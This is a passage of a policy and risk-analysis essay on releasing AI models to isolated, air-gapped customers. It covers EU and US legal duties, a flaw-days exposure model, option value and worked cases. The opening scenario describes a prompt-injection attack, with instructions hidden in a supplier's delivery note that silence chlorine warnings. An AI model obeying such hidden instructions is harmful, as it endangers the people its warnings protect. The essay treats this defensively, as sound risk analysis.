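Suppose a developer releases a new package in March 2028 and sells it to a Belgian water company, which runs it on an air-gapped network. The package's model reads sensor data and suppliers' delivery notes, and warns staff if too much chlorine is entering the water. On 1 May 2029, the developer learns that attackers have blocked these warnings at another plant by hiding instructions in a delivery note.

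Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer must alert the authorities by 2 May and send details by 4 May. It must also tell its customers and provide a remedy without delay. It immediately advises the water company to stop giving delivery notes to the model, and on 10 May a courier delivers a new filter on a signed drive. The developer has probably now met its duties under the act, even if the water company doesn't install the filter all summer.

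In June, attackers use the same trick at the water company, and a resident falls ill. If the developer had sent nothing, it would have little defence against the resident's claim, because it knew of the flaw and could have supplied a fix. Because the developer did send the filter, it can argue that the failure to install it was outside its control. The resident can reply that the model was defective when the company bought it, because it already followed hidden instructions.

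If the court agrees with the resident, the directive makes the developer fully liable for the harm, even though the water company's negligence contributed to it. The developer could then try to recover some of the money from the water company under national law. The outcome of the resident's claim would depend on how much safety the court thought people could expect from such a model in 2028, and there are no rulings yet on which to base a prediction.

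The developer should at least keep proof that the drive arrived, and ask for written reasons if the customer refuses to install the filter. Its position would be weaker if it had only emailed a download link to a site it knew had no internet connection.

### Correction and recall under the AI Act

The water company's model would probably also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it helps keep a public water supply safe. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations using it. Those rules cover accuracy as well as cybersecurity, so the developer would have to act even if the model missed chlorine leaks when no one had attacked it.

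Systems already on the market when these duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though special rules apply to those that public authorities use. An old isolated copy could stay exempt because nobody updates it.

General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and Gemini, come under separate rules. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a larger role in enforcement. These powers apply however the provider supplies the model, and the act's preamble mentions downloads and physical copies as well as online access.

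The act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, removal from service or disabling. A provider might therefore comply by making a serious attempt, even if some copies remain. It might switch off Claude in an AI Factory, refuse to renew an expiring key or demand the return of a leased server. With an ordinary air-gapped copy, the provider can do little more than tell the customer to delete the files and confirm the deletion in writing.

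The law also applies directly to the customer. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system is dangerous, and a national authority can order the organisation to take corrective action. The water company has a known address and needs the state's permission to operate, so it would probably obey. For a customer like this, a legal order can largely substitute for a remote switch, although it will take longer.

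Orders are much less useful against published weights, because taking down the file does not remove the copies people already have. The act's preamble says compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release, and gives this as a reason for developers to notify the Commission early about their most powerful models.

### Defence and classified systems

European law mostly leaves out armed forces and intelligence agencies, which run many air-gapped networks. The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, and those specifically designed to process classified information.

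The Cyber Resilience Act covers standard products even when the military uses them, so a supplier that sells the same Gemini server to a bank and a defence ministry owes both of them security updates. A special version like Claude Gov would be outside the act even if Anthropic sold it to a European ministry. The European Union encourages its members to protect excluded products at least as well as ordinary ones, but does not oblige them to. A ministry that buys such a version therefore has to write the updates, reports and support period into its contract.

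### California and New York

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Section 524B covers only medical devices, and the government had to use export controls to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The California Legislature came closest to requiring a way to shut down AI models with a 2024 bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training the largest models, developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". According to Orrick (2024), the July version would also have let state officials seek court orders, in special cases, to modify, shut down or delete a model.

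Supporters of open models objected that nobody can shut down a model once its weights are public, so the shutdown clause might in effect ban publication. By July 2024, the bill required a shutdown only of the copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. This met the objection, but a developer could have complied in full while other people kept running copies outside its control. For those copies, the bill relied on a separate rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

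Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

The law California passed a year later, SB 53, does not require a shutdown capability, security updates or recalls. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they will respond to critical safety incidents. They must report these incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody would not normally count as an incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the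 ban.

SB 53 could still help isolated customers indirectly, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to send every isolated customer a correction within 30 days and then failed to do so, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law does not require developers to make such a promise, and neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains one.

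## Working out how much higher the release bar should be

A developer can comply with SB 53 and its own framework and still deliver a model that nobody has a plan to correct. The developer can partly calculate how much safer that model should be than a hosted one. If flaws stay in the isolated copy ten times as long, it must have fewer flaws, or flaws that do less harm per day, to be as safe as the hosted copy.

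### Counting flaw-days

A flaw-day is one known flaw present in one copy of a model for one day. If people find r flaws a year in the model, a customer uses it for T years, and a host fixes each flaw D days after its discovery, the total exposure is r × T × D flaw-days.

An isolated site that receives updates every U days waits longer for a finished fix: U/2 days on average until the next update, then d days for the fix to reach the site and pass its tests. If no fix ever arrives, a flaw stays for T/2 years on average, since one found on the first day stays for all T years and one found on the last day for hardly any time.

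The numbers below are illustrative. They assume six flaws a year over three years of use, or 18 flaws in all. They also assume that a fix takes seven days to produce, updates happen every 60 days, and transfer and testing take 14 days.

| How fixes arrive | Total exposure | Average time per flaw | Flaw-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host installs each one | r × T × D | 7 days | 126 |
| In scheduled updates | r × T × (D + U/2 + d) | 51 days | 918 |
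| Never | r × T² / 2 | 1.5 years | 9,855 |

The site with scheduled updates has about seven times the exposure of the hosted service, and the copy that never gets a fix has about 78 times. These ratios do not depend on r, which is useful because the number of flaws people find in a model varies greatly with how hard they look.

Most of the benefit comes from having any update route at all, since even slow updates remove about 91% of the never-fixed copy's exposure. Delivering each fix by courier within three days, instead of with the next scheduled update, would reduce total exposure from 918 to 180.

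If nobody fixes a copy, its flaw-days grow with the square of its time in use, T. One year of use produces 1,095 flaw-days, and three years produce nine times as many, or 9,855. A customer who replaced the model every year with a version free of known flaws would have 3,285 flaw-days over three years, a third as many as a customer who kept the original.

### What isolation has to make up for

The never-fixed copy does no more harm than the hosted one if isolation cuts the harm per flaw-day about 78-fold. If isolation cuts it by less, the developer has to make up the difference before release. For example, if isolation cuts it only 20-fold, a factor of about four remains, so the isolated model should have a quarter as many flaws as a hosted model the developer would accept, or flaws that are a quarter as harmful.

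A closed network can easily provide a 78-fold reduction when the danger comes from strangers. If one in 10,000 users would use a jailbreak to hurt people, a hosted service with a million users would have 100 dangerous users. A laboratory with 500 users would have 0.05 on average, or 2,000 times fewer, and vetting should reduce the number further.

Insiders make this less reassuring. Someone at a weapons laboratory may have materials and secrets that an ordinary chatbot user lacks. If each dangerous insider could do 50 times as much damage, the reduction would be only 40-fold. That is too little for a copy that never gets a fix, but more than enough for one with scheduled updates, which needs only a sevenfold reduction. A grid operator may also have few users, but one of them might be able to black out a city.

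Isolation does not prevent a model's own errors, such as misreading a decimal point in a prescription, so the whole 78-fold gap remains for these errors. Few developers could show by testing that a model makes 78 times fewer of them, so shortening the exposure is more practical. A phone call telling staff to stop using the model for prescriptions can do that within a day, even if corrected weights never arrive.

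### Running the model as a hosted service first

A developer can also find some of the flaws before delivery by hosting the model for a few months. Suppose, again for illustration, that people initially find 12 flaws a year, and that this rate falls to about 37% of its previous level every six months (a time constant of six months). They would eventually find 12 × 0.5 = 6 flaws. After six months they would have found about 3.8, leaving 6 × e⁻¹, or about 2.2, still to be found.

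If the developer corrects the 3.8 flaws before delivery and includes the corrections in the delivered copy, that copy accumulates about 2,000 flaw-days over three years without further fixes, instead of 5,500. Another six months of hosting would leave about 0.8 flaws, so each extra month brings less benefit.

Reliability engineers have a more cautious formula. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, base it on the observation that faults that often cause failures get fixed early, while those that remain rarely cause any. If a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after a period H of use and correction is at most N/(eH), where e is about 2.718. A program that starts with six faults has a limit of 4.4 failures a year after six months.

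This formula depends on the amount of use, which a large hosted service accumulates quickly. If the service handles 1,000 times as many requests as a hospital, six months of hosting equals 500 years of use at the hospital. The limit for the hospital then falls to about one failure in 226 years.

That is much too optimistic for most language models. The formula assumes that somebody notices and fixes every failure immediately, and that fixing one fault does not affect the others, though retraining often does. If ten failures occur before anyone corrects the fault, the limit is ten times higher. The formula also assumes that the customer uses the model as the public did, which is not true of an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

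*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how much a change of use can matter. The paper is about software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In one example, the software passes 3,000 tests, only six of which cover a certain rare event. If real events occur in the same proportions as the tests, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the rare event makes up a tenth of real use, that limit rises 40-fold. Passing 300 more tests of the rare event lowers it to about 2.2 in 1,000.

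Six months of public use for help with emails therefore provides little evidence about how a model would perform in a hospital. But a fairly small trial on hospital tasks could provide much of the missing evidence.

### Why discovery may not slow down

The six-month time constant is optimistic compared with estimates for ordinary software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. When he fitted a decay curve, the number of undiscovered flaws took between 10 months and 3.5 years to halve. At those rates, between 4.0 and 5.4 of the six flaws in the example would remain undiscovered after six months of hosting.

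In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found a somewhat better result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Over 7.5 years, the rate of reported flaws from the original version roughly halved. Half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and a simple exponential curve did not fit the data. *Software Security Economics* found no decline in the rate of fixes for Mozilla's software or for two widely used web server programs.

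At a constant rate of six flaws a year, six months of hosting would reveal three, but the isolated copy would then gain new ones as fast as if the developer had never hosted the model. The copy would still accumulate 9,855 flaw-days over three years.

Later evidence looked more encouraging until developers began using AI to search for bugs. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, up to 2020, and concluded that both had become more secure. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. They found most of the April bugs with Anthropic's Mythos model, and some were 15 or 20 years old.

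A long period without newly reported flaws may therefore mean only that people lack the tools to find them. A new jailbreak technique could likewise expose weaknesses that have been in a model's weights since training. Account bans can also hide flaws, so the developer should exempt some skilled testers from bans during a trial, as OpenAI did for UK AISI.

After several researchers had escaped Firefox's protective "sandbox" in a similar way, Mozilla's engineers changed the design to block the whole approach instead of fixing each case. The AI models later tried that approach many times and failed. Similarly, removing an isolated AI model's ability to send email may stay effective for longer than a filter trained on recent attacks.

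### The value of being able to wait

A developer that makes an irreversible release gives up what economists call option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for environmental decisions. In the standard example, the owner of a piece of wild land can preserve it now and still build later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. An owner who will soon learn more about what the land is worth therefore has a reason to wait, even if they don't mind taking risks.

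Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses this value as the difference between two averages. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, it would be

option value = E[max(P, H)] − max(E[P], E[H]),

where P is the value of publishing, H is the value of keeping the model hosted, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term describes a developer that learns the truth before choosing, and the right-hand term one that has to choose now.

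Suppose publishing a model is worth 100 points if it is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Keeping it hosted is worth zero. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours it. A developer that could first learn whether the model is safe would publish only if it was, for an average of 90. The difference of 40 is the option value of waiting. If learning this takes six months and the delay reduces the average by 15 points, waiting is worth 75, which is still 25 more than publishing today.

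But waiting helps only if it produces information. If six months of hosting had a one-in-four chance of revealing the danger, waiting would be worth 45, and the developer should publish immediately. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay can itself cause irreversible damage, as when governments wait for better climate science while the planet warms. Similarly, patients may go without a useful diagnosis while a developer waits.

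The developer must also be free to decide against release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, notes that a series of steps is not a real option unless there is a meaningful choice at the end. A developer that has already promised to publish a model in June does not gain a real option by hosting it in May, although it may still find some bugs.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their options open. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a hypothetical firm compares the profits from irreversibly publishing its model with those from keeping it closed for another period and deciding again. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses similar reasoning to explain why the industry goes through long silences, bursts of reversible patches and rarer, less reversible changes. But a company that considers only its own profits and reputation ignores much of the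 harm to other people, so it will tend to commit to a release too early.

### Where counting flaw-days misleads

Counting flaw-days gives a rude answer the same weight as a recipe for a pathogen. Suppose an average flaw-day costs €100, so the never-fixed copy costs about €1 million and the hosted one €12,600. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the model can help somebody cause a €10 billion disaster with a single answer, the expected cost of each rises by €10 million, and quick patches barely reduce that increase. Developers need to find and remove such an ability before any release, including a hosted one.

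The number of copies matters too. If each isolated customer has a 1% chance of employing someone who would use the model to attack outsiders, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 such customers does. A shared flaw can also make every copy fail on the same day. A city can cope if one hospital loses its model, because patients can go to another hospital, but not if every hospital loses its model at once.

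Fixing the hosted copy can put isolated copies in more danger, since attackers can learn from the fix. Suppose they exploit a flaw five times as heavily once a fix is out. In the example with scheduled updates, the isolated copy has a flaw for seven days before the fix exists and 44 days afterwards. Counting those 44 days five times raises the copy's exposure from about seven times the hosted level to about 32 times. The never-fixed copy's exposure rises from 78 times the hosted level to nearly 390 times.

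Developers can reduce this effect by publishing less about each flaw. To protect people who are slow to update, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. A delay that long would protect a site that updates every 60 days, but no delay is long enough to protect a copy that will never be updated.

The model also counts a flaw only from its discovery, although an attacker may have known about it for months. Shi and colleagues therefore measure a flaw's "exploitable lifetime" in a particular system, from when the flaw first appears to the day the system's owner installs the patch. By that measure, if all 18 flaws were in the weights from the start, the never-fixed copy has 19,710 flaw-days and the hosted one has about 9,980, so the ratio falls from 78 to about two. Quick patching is a big advantage against attackers who copy published methods, but a much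 smaller one against those who find flaws themselves and keep them secret.

A customer that never looks for flaws will report none, so a developer should not treat a lack of reports from an isolated customer as evidence either way. It should instead estimate the discovery rate from its hosted copies and from paid testers.

Refusing to supply a model can also lead to harm, because the customer may use a more harmful one instead. Suppose the developer's isolated model would do 10 units of harm and the customer's alternative would do 15. If there is an 80% chance that the customer will use the alternative, the expected harm from refusing is 12 units, so supplying the model is safer. If the chance is 50%, the expected harm from refusing falls to 7.5 units, so refusing is safer. This argument for supplying the model fails if the alternative lacks the dangerous ability that made the developer hesitate.

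*Who Does Withholding Delay?* works this out for the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding may mostly hold back the defenders. The paper treats being unable to recall the weights as a separate drawback of publishing.

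The paper's simulation covered 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, and keeping the model hosted came out best in 18%. But hosting's share fell to 8% when the assumptions varied over a narrower range and rose to 32% over a wider one, so the percentages don't show how often each policy is right. The paper is more useful for the questions it recommends asking, such as how long each group would need to find a substitute and how many additional people a release would enable to do harm.

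### A procedure for deciding

The developer should first establish who can fix the model, who can stop it, and how quickly each can act. A contract that promises updates every 60 days is weaker evidence than a rehearsal where the customer installs a harmless test update. If nobody can show that a part of the system, such as the weights, will ever receive a fix, the developer should use the never-fixed figure for that part.

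The developer should then test the model on the assumption that its flaws cannot be fixed after release. Testers should leave out safeguards that will not exist at the site, and retrain the weights if the customer or a thief could do so. They should use tasks like the customer's, with extra tests of rare but dangerous ones, and allow for attack tools improving while the model is in use. After that, the developer can compare the longer exposure to unpatched flaws with the protection that isolation gives, separately for misuse and for errors.

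Several decisions are then possible, and some can be combined.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Release | Isolation and updates make up for the longer exposure, and no single misuse would be catastrophic |
| Hosted operation first | A few months of use would probably settle the main doubt, and the developer can still say no |
| Reduced model | The danger comes from knowledge, tools or functions that the customer can do without |
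| Fixed term | The risk is acceptable now but will grow, and somebody can enforce an end date |
| Refusal | A catastrophic misuse remains possible after every other measure, or nobody at the site can stop the model |

Published advice covers parts of this question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis before anyone publishes weights, and for independent evaluation of models that might help to make weapons of mass destruction. It describes publishing the weights of models that can do so as irresponsible. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups. Unless a copy leaks, each stage commits the developer only for the copies it has already handed over.

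These criteria mostly concern what a model can do and how many people receive it. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, two equally capable models can warrant different release decisions. A capable model in a hospital that has practised its update procedure may be safer than a weaker one in a million homes.

### A hospital, a classified network and a household robot

Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on its own isolated server to summarise patient records and suggest drug doses. The hospital can install updates every 60 days, so its exposure is about seven times that of a hosted service. The main danger is wrong doses. Misuse is a minor worry because the hospital knows its staff and records what they do.

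The developer could first host the model for hospitals that allow it, to collect errors from real clinical work. It could then deliver a version whose suggestions pass through ordinary dosing software, which rejects anything outside fixed limits. The hospital would also name a pharmacist on each shift who can switch off dose suggestions after a phone warning. If warnings arrive within a day of discovery, the 18 flaws in the example produce at most 18 flaw-days instead of 918, though doctors would have no dose suggestions until a fix arrives. If the hospital cannot provide a pharmacist for this role, the developer should supply only the summaries.

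The classified network belongs to the weapons laboratory with 500 users, which this time expects no updates for three years. Under the dangerous-insider assumption, isolation cuts the harm from misuse 40-fold, about half the reduction needed. The laboratory could make up the difference by letting only 50 people use the model for the most dangerous subjects, which cuts that harm by another factor of ten. The developer should still check how dangerous a leaked copy could become, and refuse to supply the model if a leak could be catastrophic and the laboratory cannot protect the weights.

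Errors are harder to deal with at the laboratory, because the whole 78-fold gap remains. Its scientists could first try a hosted copy on unclassified problems, which would resemble their secret work more than public use does. On the closed network, they should use the model only where they can check its answers by separate calculation or experiment. The laboratory can set its own date for either reapproving the model or deleting it, instead of relying on an expiring key.

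The household robot is the hardest of the three to release safely. Its maker plans to sell a million, each with a language model that interprets spoken requests and directs a mechanical arm. The maker cannot vet the owners, and a robot can hurt a child even if nobody attacks it. Most robots will be online, so suppose that 95% install each fix a week after it is ready and 5% never install any. The average is then about 730 flaw-days per robot. The 5% account for two-thirds of that, so dealing with them would reduce the average more than speeding up updates for the rest.

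A fixed term would do that. If the language model stops after 90 days without an update, a robot that never connects accumulates about 67 flaw-days instead of 9,855, and the average falls to about 240. The robot could keep a few simple functions that do not use the language model. The fixed term would also limit the harm if the maker went bankrupt, but owners would then lose much of what they had paid for, so the maker should tell them about this risk before they buy.

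The maker should also reduce what the model can do. A robot that tidies rooms does not need advanced chemistry, and a separate controller can limit the arm's speed and force whatever commands the model sends. Before selling a million robots, the maker could run a few hundred in homes where someone can watch them and press a stop button. If it cannot afford the controller or the expiry mechanism, it should sell the robot without the language model.
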